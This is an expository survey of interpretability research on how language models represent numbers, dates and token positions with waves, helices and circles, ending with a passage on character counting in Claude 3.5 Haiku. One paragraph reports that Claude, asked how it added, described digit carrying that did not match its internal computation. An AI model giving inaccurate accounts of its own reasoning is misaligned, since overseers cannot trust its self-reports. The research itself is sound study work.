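Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such waves in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model with about 1.5 billion weights. They first trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly. GPT-2-XL has a separate token for each of these numbers, so, like the small networks, it receives each number as a label and does not see its digits. Zhou and colleagues put the number embeddings in numerical order and took their Fourier transform, which had spikes at periods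 of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 completes two cycles in every five numbers, so its value at a whole number, like that of a wave of period 5, depends only on the remainder after division by 5.

Multiplying a layer's output by the unembedding matrix shows which answers' scores that layer raises. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the one in layer 45 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. Most layers also raised the scores of numbers close to the right answer, 108. Adding up the five largest waves in the final logits was enough to identify 108, because the long waves give the answer's rough location and the short ones separate it from nearby numbers.

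To test this division of labour, Zhou and colleagues filtered the waves out of different parts of the model. Short waves here have a period of about 10 or less. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The kinds of errors the model made are better evidence than its drop in accuracy, since almost any damage makes a model less accurate. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

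The model learns the waves from general text rather than from practice at addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model of the same design on sums alone, it didn't develop the spikes. Its accuracy was 94.4%, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings.

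They also looked for signs of the waves in models whose activations they could not inspect. All of GPT-4's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. This fits the account, but other methods could produce the same errors. For example, a person who forgets to carry a 1 into the tens column gets an answer that is 10 too low.

### Helices for numbers, circles for dates

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models without training them further: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number $a$ combine waves with a straight line:

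$$h_a \approx C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\!\top},$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the residual stream. A line and a single circle would make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is one step higher and a little further round. Here four circles share the same line.

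A curve can fit activations well without the model using it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for use with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activations for that number with the helix fitted to $a$, and measured how much the logit for $a+b$ rose. At the most effective layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. The nine largest principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

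The helix only partly explains how these models represent numbers. It did worse than principal components when GPT-J had to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, multiply by 1.5, or solve $x - a = 0$.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two helices, but they suspect that it uses the addition formulas for sines and cosines. Researchers have found several ways that small networks get from circles for the inputs to a circle for the sum, so finding the helices does not show which one GPT-J uses. The helix for $a+b$ also had less influence in Llama than in the other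 two models.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B automatically and found circular arrangements of the weekdays and of the months, which probably reflect regularities in the training text. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do modular addition with days and months.

### A bag of heuristics

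*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) also studies GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but reaches a different conclusion. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models combine many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than using a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

The running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama-3-8B fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Another neuron might fire whenever the first number is even. Many rules like these each add a little to the score of 158, although no single rule identifies it.

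About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of rules by looking at how neurons responded, then used a program to compare each neuron with each rule. The program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems.

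The 91% depends partly on a generous standard, because a neuron needed an overlap of only 60% with the pattern a rule predicts. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose rules people would recognise. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected them to have too few. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong.

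The two accounts overlap. A neuron that fires for even numbers follows a simple rule, but its response is also a wave of period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves and straight lines to the inputs of the most important neurons in GPT-J, and the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The accounts differ on coordination. If a model adds with waves, neurons with the same period should work together to produce the correct angle, whereas unrelated rules would not be expected to fit together in this way.

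Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude also adds numbers using two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. This resembles the split between long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. When researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, its reply described the standard method of carrying digits. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it did the sum.

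A model's mistakes can be more informative, though they are only a starting point. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, often got the tens digit wrong when multiplying. In 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the correct parity (odd or even), compared with about 44% expected by chance. The model may track parity more reliably than exact digits. Bolton and colleagues found no such pattern in Llama and Gemma models of similar size, and did not intervene on any model's activations to test the idea.

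### Spikes without usable information

Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 are very common. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in every text-trained system they examined, including word embeddings that predate transformers. They found the same spikes without any model, by taking the Fourier transform of a list of how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A list of word counts can't add, so the spikes alone are not evidence of arithmetic.

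Fu and colleagues then compared models trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. One was a transformer and another was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. For each, they trained a probe, a small model that tries to read a chosen quantity from activations. Here the probe was linear and had to read a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers:

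$$\kappa = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

where $T$ is the number of possible remainders, in this case 10. The transformer scored 85, which means that the probe got about 87% of the digits right. The LSTM stayed at chance, although its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

The numbers can be sorted into classes by their remainder when divided by $T$. Between-class scatter measures how far apart the class averages are, and within-class scatter measures how far the members of each class spread around their own average. Fu and colleagues prove that the total Fourier power at period $T$ and its harmonics (the shorter waves that also repeat every $T$ numbers) equals the between-class scatter multiplied by the number of embeddings. The Fourier power at these periods therefore contains no information about how much the classes overlap.

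A small version of their construction shows the difference. Give each number from 0 to 24 a single value,

$$e = r + Bm,$$

where $r$ is the remainder after division by 5 and $m$ is the number of complete fives. For 13, $r = 3$ and $m = 2$. If $B = 0.1$, its value is 3.2, and the other numbers with remainder 3 lie between 3 and 3.4. Each class has its own short stretch of the line, so four cuts separate all five classes. If $B = 2$, the value of 13 is 7, which is also the value of 16, although 16 has remainder 1.

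| | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class scatter | 2 | 2 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.02 | 8 |
| Fourier power at period 5 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Best possible accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 36% |

Guessing would give 20%. In both versions, the power at period 5 is well above the power at neighbouring frequencies, so an analyst who looked only for a spike would treat them alike. The theorem shows that, with enough numbers, the power can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe is barely better than chance.

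Fu and colleagues also state that a linear probe can't beat chance if the power is zero. This is slightly too strong, because zero power only guarantees that the class averages are equal. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even numbers and the odd numbers both average 0, yet a probe that labels negative values even and positive values odd is right four times out of six. A missing spike therefore strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the remainder is hard to read.

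Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can search for a direction in which the classes are far apart compared with their spread. In the LSTM, the best ratio of separation to spread was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's kappa for the last digit from chance to 39.

The transformer's spikes depend only on how often each number appears in the training text, but how well a probe can read the last digit depends on the contexts in which numbers appear. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the spikes survived but the probe fell to chance. When they swapped in runs of numbers from other documents, which kept the usual sequences of numbers but separated them from the surrounding words, the probe's kappa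 fell from 85 to 29.

Training on arithmetic alone can also make remainders readable, but the result depends on how the numbers are encoded. When numbers of up to nine digits are split into tokens of up to three digits, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, apart from carries. Transformers trained on such sums developed clear periods of 2, 5 and 10. When the sums were small enough that each number was one token, the embeddings varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance. Switching to base 15 gave readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

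None of this overturns the earlier findings about addition. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in pretrained models with up to 671 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues had also removed the waves and observed the errors they predicted, which they could not have learned from an analysis of word counts.

### Months on a circle, sums in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" and found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not turn half a circle, even though the twelve months on a circle look just like the clocks in small networks.

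The model's mistakes already count against rotation. When asked which month falls up to 24 months after another, it was always right if the answer was in the same calendar year, but right only 55% of the time if the count ran past December. A circle has no first month, so a rotation would treat the two cases alike.

To find where the model does the calculation, Feucht and colleagues patched small subspaces of its activations instead of whole vectors. For the starting month, the method works as follows:

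1. Run the model on two questions, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October".
2. Choose a layer and a small set of directions in the residual stream at the final token.
3. In the run about April, replace the activations along those directions with the ones from the run about October, and leave the rest alone.
4. Check whether the model now answers "December", as if the question had been "two months after October".

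If $h_o$ is the original activation vector, $h_c$ is the one from the other question, and the columns of $R$ are the chosen directions, the patched vector is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o).$$

An optimiser adjusts $R$, but not the model, until the swaps work as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues then test $R$ on new pairs of questions.

For problems about months, eight of the 4,096 dimensions were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time, and swapping the number of months to add worked 97.5% of the time. Just after that MLP, success at swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the final answer now worked 85% of the time. This suggests the MLP combines the two inputs. The results for weekdays and hours were similar, and in ordinary sums the answer also became available after this MLP.

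At the final token in layer 18, however, the month circle was missing. A probe could find it at the starting month's token throughout the model, but at the final token it appeared reliably only from about layer 22, after the model had combined the inputs.

The most convincing test moved activations between different tasks. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Across such patches, it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers months questions correctly without patching. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so a twelve-month circle could not distinguish them, yet patching them into sums produced different numbers.

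Patches from months into sums gave the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the hundreds digit stays undetermined because questions about months never require the model to represent it.

The patches also show where some wrong answers come from. When the model failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", patching into a sum still produced the correct total, here 30, in 63% of interventions. The right answer is June, since 30 months is two years and six months. So in many of its mistakes, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this conversion.

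### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the subspace for the sum. They kept those whose output weights overlapped with it by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold they chose by eye. Only 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the MLP in that layer. They then measured accuracy with these neurons switched off, and with every other neuron in that MLP switched off instead:

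| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", which both come to 13. Most of the extra errors in addition came from sums of large numbers, so the threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods.

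These neurons also show how Llama can multiply waves. Each neuron in its MLPs computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, which is called gating. In one period-5 neuron, for questions about hours, one sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons respond to the two inputs separately in this way. GPT-J has no gates, so this doesn't explain how it combines its helices.

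The outputs of the neurons in each group can be drawn as arrows on the plane for that group's period, and the arrows add up to one that points at the angle of the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 arrows add up to the angle for 22, which is the same as the angle for 2. We would not expect this coordination from a bag of unrelated rules, even though a single neuron can look like a simple rule. The short periods help separate the right answer from nearby numbers. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring ones with the wrong parity.

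Feucht and colleagues also tried to steer the model by editing the waves directly. They trained probes on ordinary sums to read the sine and cosine of the total at each period, then used the probes' directions to change the total in other tasks. In "four months after March" the total is 7, so changing it to 6 should give June. For each period $T$ they measured the radius $r_T$ of the point on its circle and moved the point to

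$$\alpha\, r_T\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\cdot 6}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\cdot 6}{T}\Big).$$

On average across all prompts, this moved the answers towards the intended targets in every task. But the researchers set the scaling factor $\alpha$ to 10, which makes the waves ten times their natural size. The results also varied between prompts. Steering mostly failed for "three months after January" but worked for most targets with "seven months after January". The test shows that these directions have the predicted meaning in tasks the probes were not trained on, but not that they determine the answer at their normal strength. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the waves alone may not override later computation. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they use activations the model itself produced.

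The account fits weekdays less well. Patching between sums and weekdays worked as predicted only if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The same neurons matter for weekdays, but the researchers do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

Llama numbers the months, adds, and converts the total back to a month, as many people would. Its method of addition is less familiar, because it uses waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The natural algorithm for a machine would have been rotation around a twelve-month circle, and an interpreter who reasoned from the structure of the calendar would have looked for a period of 12 and missed the others. Reading this mechanism needed no new mathematics, but interpreters had to find out which sum the model was computing.

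This finding seems to conflict with what Engels and colleagues reported, that models use their circles for modular addition. Part of the conflict may come from different meanings of "use". The model has to read the starting month from somewhere, so changing the circle at that month's token could change the answer even if the model never adds by rotating around the circle. The models studied also differ, and Feucht and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism extends beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

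### The gaps between the weekdays

Engels and colleagues report that the circles represent time as continuous, so a point between Monday and Tuesday on the seven-day circle might stand for late on Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week, then moved an early-layer activation around it at a steady speed. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. This suggests seven separate states arranged in a circle.

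Adding a clock time to a day shifts the activation in the expected direction, but by 6.3° at most, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart on the ring. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the prediction. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring, one that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

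Fitting a curve to a few known points does not show that the model uses the rest of the curve. The helix for numbers has better support, because Kantamneni and Tegmark left some numbers out of the fit and found that those numbers still followed the helix.

### The order of checks

A researcher who suspects that a language model computes with waves can test the idea in four steps, from least to most demanding. Failure means something different at each step.

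1. Take the spectrum of the embeddings or activations. If no period stands out, the inputs may be in the wrong order, as they first were in Nguyen's multiplication network. If no sensible order helps, waves are probably the wrong description.
2. Train a probe to read the remainder at the suspected period. If it fails despite a clear spike, the spike may only reflect how often each number appears in text, as in the LSTM. The remainder could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, so it is worth trying a nonlinear one.
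3. Intervene on the structure, preferably with activations of natural size. If nothing changes, the model may not use the structure at that layer and token, or another part may supply the same information. The measurement may also be too coarse, as accuracy was when Rangamani removed single frequencies from a recurrent network.
4. Predict the effect of the same structure in another task. If this fails, the explanation may still hold for the original task, but the mechanism is narrower than it seemed. The two tasks may also label their inputs differently. Without the shift in numbering, patching between sums and weekdays would have looked like a failure, even though both tasks rely on the same neurons.

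## Separating built-in from learned structure: positional encodings

The designers of many language models build in sine and cosine waves to represent word order, so finding these waves in a trained model tells an interpreter only about its design. But training determines which waves each attention head uses and for what purpose, and an interpreter can learn that only by studying the trained model.

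### Why a transformer needs to be told the word order

To score tokens, an attention head computes a query vector from the token that is collecting information and a key vector from each token it might collect from. Each score is the dot product of the query and a key, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the queries and keys depend only on the words, so do the scores. A head at "bites" that could see the whole sentence would then collect the same information from "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

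*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, solved this by adding a vector of sines and cosines to each token's embedding, with wavelengths from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. Moving a fixed number of tokens along the text rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues expected this to help heads learn to attend by relative position. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results.

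GPT-2 learns a vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so any periodicity in these vectors comes from training and was not built in by its designers. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia found that the vectors form a helix. In the smallest GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions account for about 90% of the variance, and the helix was clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models he plotted. He could not explain why training favours this shape. One commenter suggested that it lets an attention head look back a given number of tokens by applying the same rotation at every position.

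### Rotating the queries and keys

Llama 3, Gemma and many other models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu et al., 2021) introduced. RoPE rotates the queries and keys and leaves the embeddings unchanged. In a head whose queries and keys have 64 entries, it splits each vector into 32 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position.

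Write $R(m)$ for the matrix that carries out all 32 rotations at position $m$. Undoing the rotation for position $m$ and then applying the one for position $n$ leaves a rotation for the difference, so $R(m)^\top R(n) = R(n-m)$. For a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$, the score is therefore

$$\big(R(m)q\big)^\top\big(R(n)k\big) = q^\top R(m)^\top R(n)\,k = q^\top R(n-m)\,k.$$

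The positions now affect the score only through the distance between the tokens.

Since $R(m)R(n) = R(m+n)$, these matrices are a group representation of the integers under addition. The networks trained on clock arithmetic learned such rotations, but here the designers chose them. Su and colleagues required the score to depend on position only through distance, and derived the rotations from that. In *A Circular Argument* (2025), van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues later proved that RoPE is one of the most general solutions for one-dimensional data such as text.

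The requirement does not fix how fast each pair turns. Su and colleagues used $10{,}000^{-2i/d}$ radians per token for pair $i$ in a head of size $d$, counting from zero. With $d = 64$, pair 0 turns by 1 radian per token and completes a turn in $2\pi \approx 6.28$ tokens. Pair 31 turns by $10{,}000^{-62/64} \approx 0.000133$ radians per token and needs about 47,000 tokens. Each pair takes a third longer than the one before it. *Momentum Attention* (2026) lists these values among others:

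| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 26.5 |
| 15 | 0.0133 | 471 |
| 25 | 0.00075 | 8,379 |
| 31 | 0.000133 | 47,117 |

Suppose a query and a key point in the same direction in every pair before the rotations. At distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 tokens, pair 0 contributes 1, 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99 times its maximum, so its contribution is very sensitive to small changes in distance. Pair 31 still contributes 0.99 times its maximum at a distance of 1,000 tokens, so the model can use it to compare the content of two tokens almost regardless of where they are.

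At a distance of 6, pair 0 returns to 0.96. The same near-repetition made a single frequency unreliable on the 113-hour clock. Other frequencies again remove the ambiguity, since pair 1 contributes −0.21 at that distance.

### Attending by position or by content

Su and colleagues argued that RoPE is useful because it makes attention weaken with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*. The weakening appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, but when they are random, the expected attention score is zero at every distance. They also prove that, for any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key that gets the most attention when it is at that distance.

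A head that always attends to the previous token shows how this works. Give every token the same key $k$ and the same query $q = R(-1)k$. The score is then

$$q^\top R(n-m)\,k = k^\top R(n-m+1)\,k,$$

which is largest when $n = m - 1$, whatever the words are. By making $k$ longer, such a head can put as much of its attention as we like on the previous token, for texts up to any fixed length. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without positional encoding can't do this.

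They found heads much like this one in Gemma 7B, whose queries and keys each have 128 pairs. For each pair, they measured the average length of its part of the query and of the key, which limits how much the pair can contribute to a score. Most of the length was in the slow pairs. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the fast pairs; one attended to the current token and the other to the previous one. RoPE does not rotate value vectors, which hold the information a head copies, and these vectors showed no such preference for certain pairs. The pattern in the queries and keys is therefore probably a learned response to the rotations.

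Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning. Over a long enough text even these pairs rotate out of alignment, which would interfere with matching by content. To test this, they trained models with 2 billion weights from scratch and left some pairs unrotated. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on two datasets:

| Pairs rotated | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
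| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |

The models did at least as well without rotation in the slowest quarter of pairs, as Barbero and colleagues predicted. But the gains were small, and on Wiki leaving the fastest quarter unrotated also helped slightly. The experiment shows that the model works without rotating its slowest pairs, but it doesn't show that those pairs carry meaning.

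### Scoring every head

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, made the distinction precise by looking at how a head's attention scores change when the earlier tokens swap positions. A head acts positionally if its scores stay with the positions, and symbolically if they move with the tokens. They prove that a head can do both on the same input only if it gives all the earlier tokens equal scores.

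They measured this in Gemma-2-2b, using prompts that list 256 people and their favourite colours and then ask about one of them. For each head, they swapped blocks of the prompt and checked whether the attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the text (symbolic). Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and those in late layers were mostly symbolic.

Urrutia and colleagues then treated each pair of coordinates as a separate small head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally, and the researchers report similar results for four other models. For the fastest pairs, some heads scored high on both measures, which means their attention was close to uniform. This seems to conflict with the finding that the fastest pairs drive the previous-token head in Gemma 7B. But the scoring averages attention over whole blocks, so it may smooth out a pattern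 that repeats every few tokens.

To test whether frequency causes the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head and a single frequency, which they chose. In one task, the model receives a list of symbols and a number $j$, and has to return the symbol at position $j$. A purely positional head can solve this with a suitable frequency. If the pair completes more than one turn over the list, several positions can share the highest score, and if it turns too slowly, neighbouring positions are hard to tell apart. In the other task, the model has to return the entry that contains a given symbol, wherever it is, and a head with no rotation solves it.

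As expected, the trained models did very badly on the positional task when the frequency was too low and on the retrieval task when it was too high. In the positional task, they did worst when the answer was in the middle of the list, while in the retrieval task they did worst when it was near the ends.

In a third task, the model must find the last entry that contains a symbol appearing at least twice, which requires both content and position. Models with one frequency failed, but models with one unrotated pair and one rotating pair succeeded if the rotating pair did not turn too fast.

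These experiments establish cause and effect only in very small models. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, that removes one frequency's contribution to a head's scores and measures how much the head's attention changes. Heads that strongly tend to retrieve earlier text depended more on low frequencies. This measurement doesn't show whether the model's answers also change.

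A head's important frequencies seem to be fairly stable. In *FASA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the pairs that best reproduce a head's choice of tokens. In heads with 64 pairs, the best eight picked out about half of the whole head's 256 highest-scoring tokens, while a random choice of tokens would include fewer than 4% of them. The best pairs overlapped by more than 70% between datasets.

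An analyst can also estimate how much position could matter to a head without running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, compares the change that the rotations make to a head's scoring matrix with the matrix at distance zero:

$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta = 1, 2, 4, \dots \text{ of } \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R(\Delta) - I)\, W_K\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert^2}.$$

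Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared entries. If $\rho = 0$, the scores cannot depend on any of the distances tested. In four models, $\rho$ was low for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. A high $\rho$ is less informative, because the head may still ignore position on the inputs it receives.

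### How position reaches one head in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, followed positional information through ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer trained on protein sequences. Cells start nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, though they often remove it later. When Jedryszek and Crook masked the first amino acid, the model usually predicted methionine. It did so even for most proteins in a set of 500 that begin with a different amino acid.

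One head in the last layer supplies most of this signal by attending to a marker at the start of the sequence. The marker's key hardly changes when the mask moves, so the information that the mask is in first place must come from the query. To see how it gets there, Jedryszek and Crook masked amino acids further along and replaced parts of the head's query with those from first place. The model predicted methionine 34% of the time with only the unrotated query from first place, 1% with only the rotation, and 93% with both.

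They then split the head's score for the marker by frequency. Each pair contributes the length of its part of the query times the length of its part of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. In the fastest pair, the query's length was 1.14 in first place and 0.15 at position 10. Earlier layers must have produced that difference, because a rotation cannot change a length. The cosine also fell, from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Over all the pairs, Jedryszek and Crook attribute 39% of the difference in score to lengths and 61% to angles. The 61% may include learned effects as well as the built-in rotation, because earlier layers can also change the query's direction before RoPE rotates it.

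Finally, they kept the mask at the first position but gave the query the rotations for other positions, from 3 before the first to 50 after it. Methionine's lead over the closest alternative rose and fell about every six positions. This period matches the 6.28 tokens that the fastest rotary pair takes to complete a turn, though someone who saw only the curve might look for a biological reason.

Removing the rotation at the masked token in any one layer did not stop the model from predicting methionine. Removal only takes away a helpful signal, whereas a wrong rotation turns the query away from the marker's key. Someone who tested only removal could have concluded that the rotation did not matter.

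### Checking where a period comes from

How much of a periodic pattern can be a discovery depends on what the designers left open:

| Encoding | Fixed by the designers | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | The waves and their frequencies | How heads read them |
| Learned, as in GPT-2 | One vector per position | Everything about the vectors, including any waves |
| Rotary | The rotations and their speeds | The length and direction of queries and keys in each pair |
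| Rotary with learned speeds | The rotations | The speeds as well |

*AdaRoPE* (2026) is an example of the last kind, in which each head learns its own frequencies. The frequencies in such a model would themselves be a finding about what it learned.

An interpreter who finds a wave should first check what it varies with. Waves from rotary encodings vary with token position, but the helices for numbers in Llama-3.1-8B vary with the number's value. The number stays at the same position in the prompt whatever its value, so the rotations cannot have produced the helices directly.

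If the wave does vary with position, the next step is to compare its period with the built-in ones. These depend on the model. Llama 3, for example, uses a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000. Only a close match is evidence that the wave is built in, because in the example with 32 pairs, every period between 6.28 and 47,117 tokens is within about 16% of a built-in one.

The analyst also needs to pair the coordinates correctly. Su and colleagues paired neighbouring entries, but *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that the four models it covers pair entry $j$ with entry $j + d/2$. In a head of size 64, this pairs entry 0 with entry 32, so grouping entry 0 with entry 1 would mix two frequencies.

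A close match can still be a coincidence, so the analyst should change the encoding while keeping the weights fixed. Shifting the rotations, as Jedryszek and Crook did, shows whether the output follows them. Changing a speed would be a sharper test. If the fastest pair turned half as fast, a rhythm inherited from the encoding should double from about 6.3 tokens to about 12.6, while a rhythm that comes from the text should stay the same. Such a large change might damage the model, so a smaller one would be safer.

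Comparing models with different encodings avoids this damage. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) compares seven models with three positional schemes. Three of the models have heads of the same size, and their attention structure still differed according to positional scheme. In the rotary models, the scores of heads that attend to the previous token oscillated with the rotary periods. Separately trained models differ in other ways too, so the cleanest comparison would train the same model twice and change only the encoding. The periods that disappear without the rotations would be the ones inherited from the encoding.

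Even when a period comes from the positional encoding, a head learns to rely on it, and the interpreter still has to find out what the head uses it for. These encodings all count tokens, which vary in length, so a model that needs its position in characters within a line of text has to learn to compute it.

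## Choosing between a list of features and a curve: how a model counts characters

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a language model trained on them has to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It describes the same computation both as a list of separate features and as the movement of a curve, so it is useful for comparing the drawbacks of the two kinds of description.

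One prompt has an implied limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line first. In a second prompt, the atomic number is 50, and adding "tin" brings the line to only 46. Haiku breaks the line in the first case and writes "tin" in the second.

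To predict a newline, Haiku needs the number of characters so far in the line, the width of earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word, which it has not yet written. Its input tokens carry no information about their length. For their measurements, the researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually predicted the newlines correctly.

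### A count that does not lie on a line

The simplest way to store a number is as a distance along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1, and it explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). This result alone does not establish that the model stores the count on a line.

The researchers also averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. It took six components to capture 95% of the variance, whereas one would capture nearly all of it if the count were on a line. In the first three components, the averages trace a curve like a helix, and in the other three a more complicated twist. The probe succeeded because it could combine many coordinates into a value that rises almost steadily with the count. A curve like this is called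 a feature manifold.

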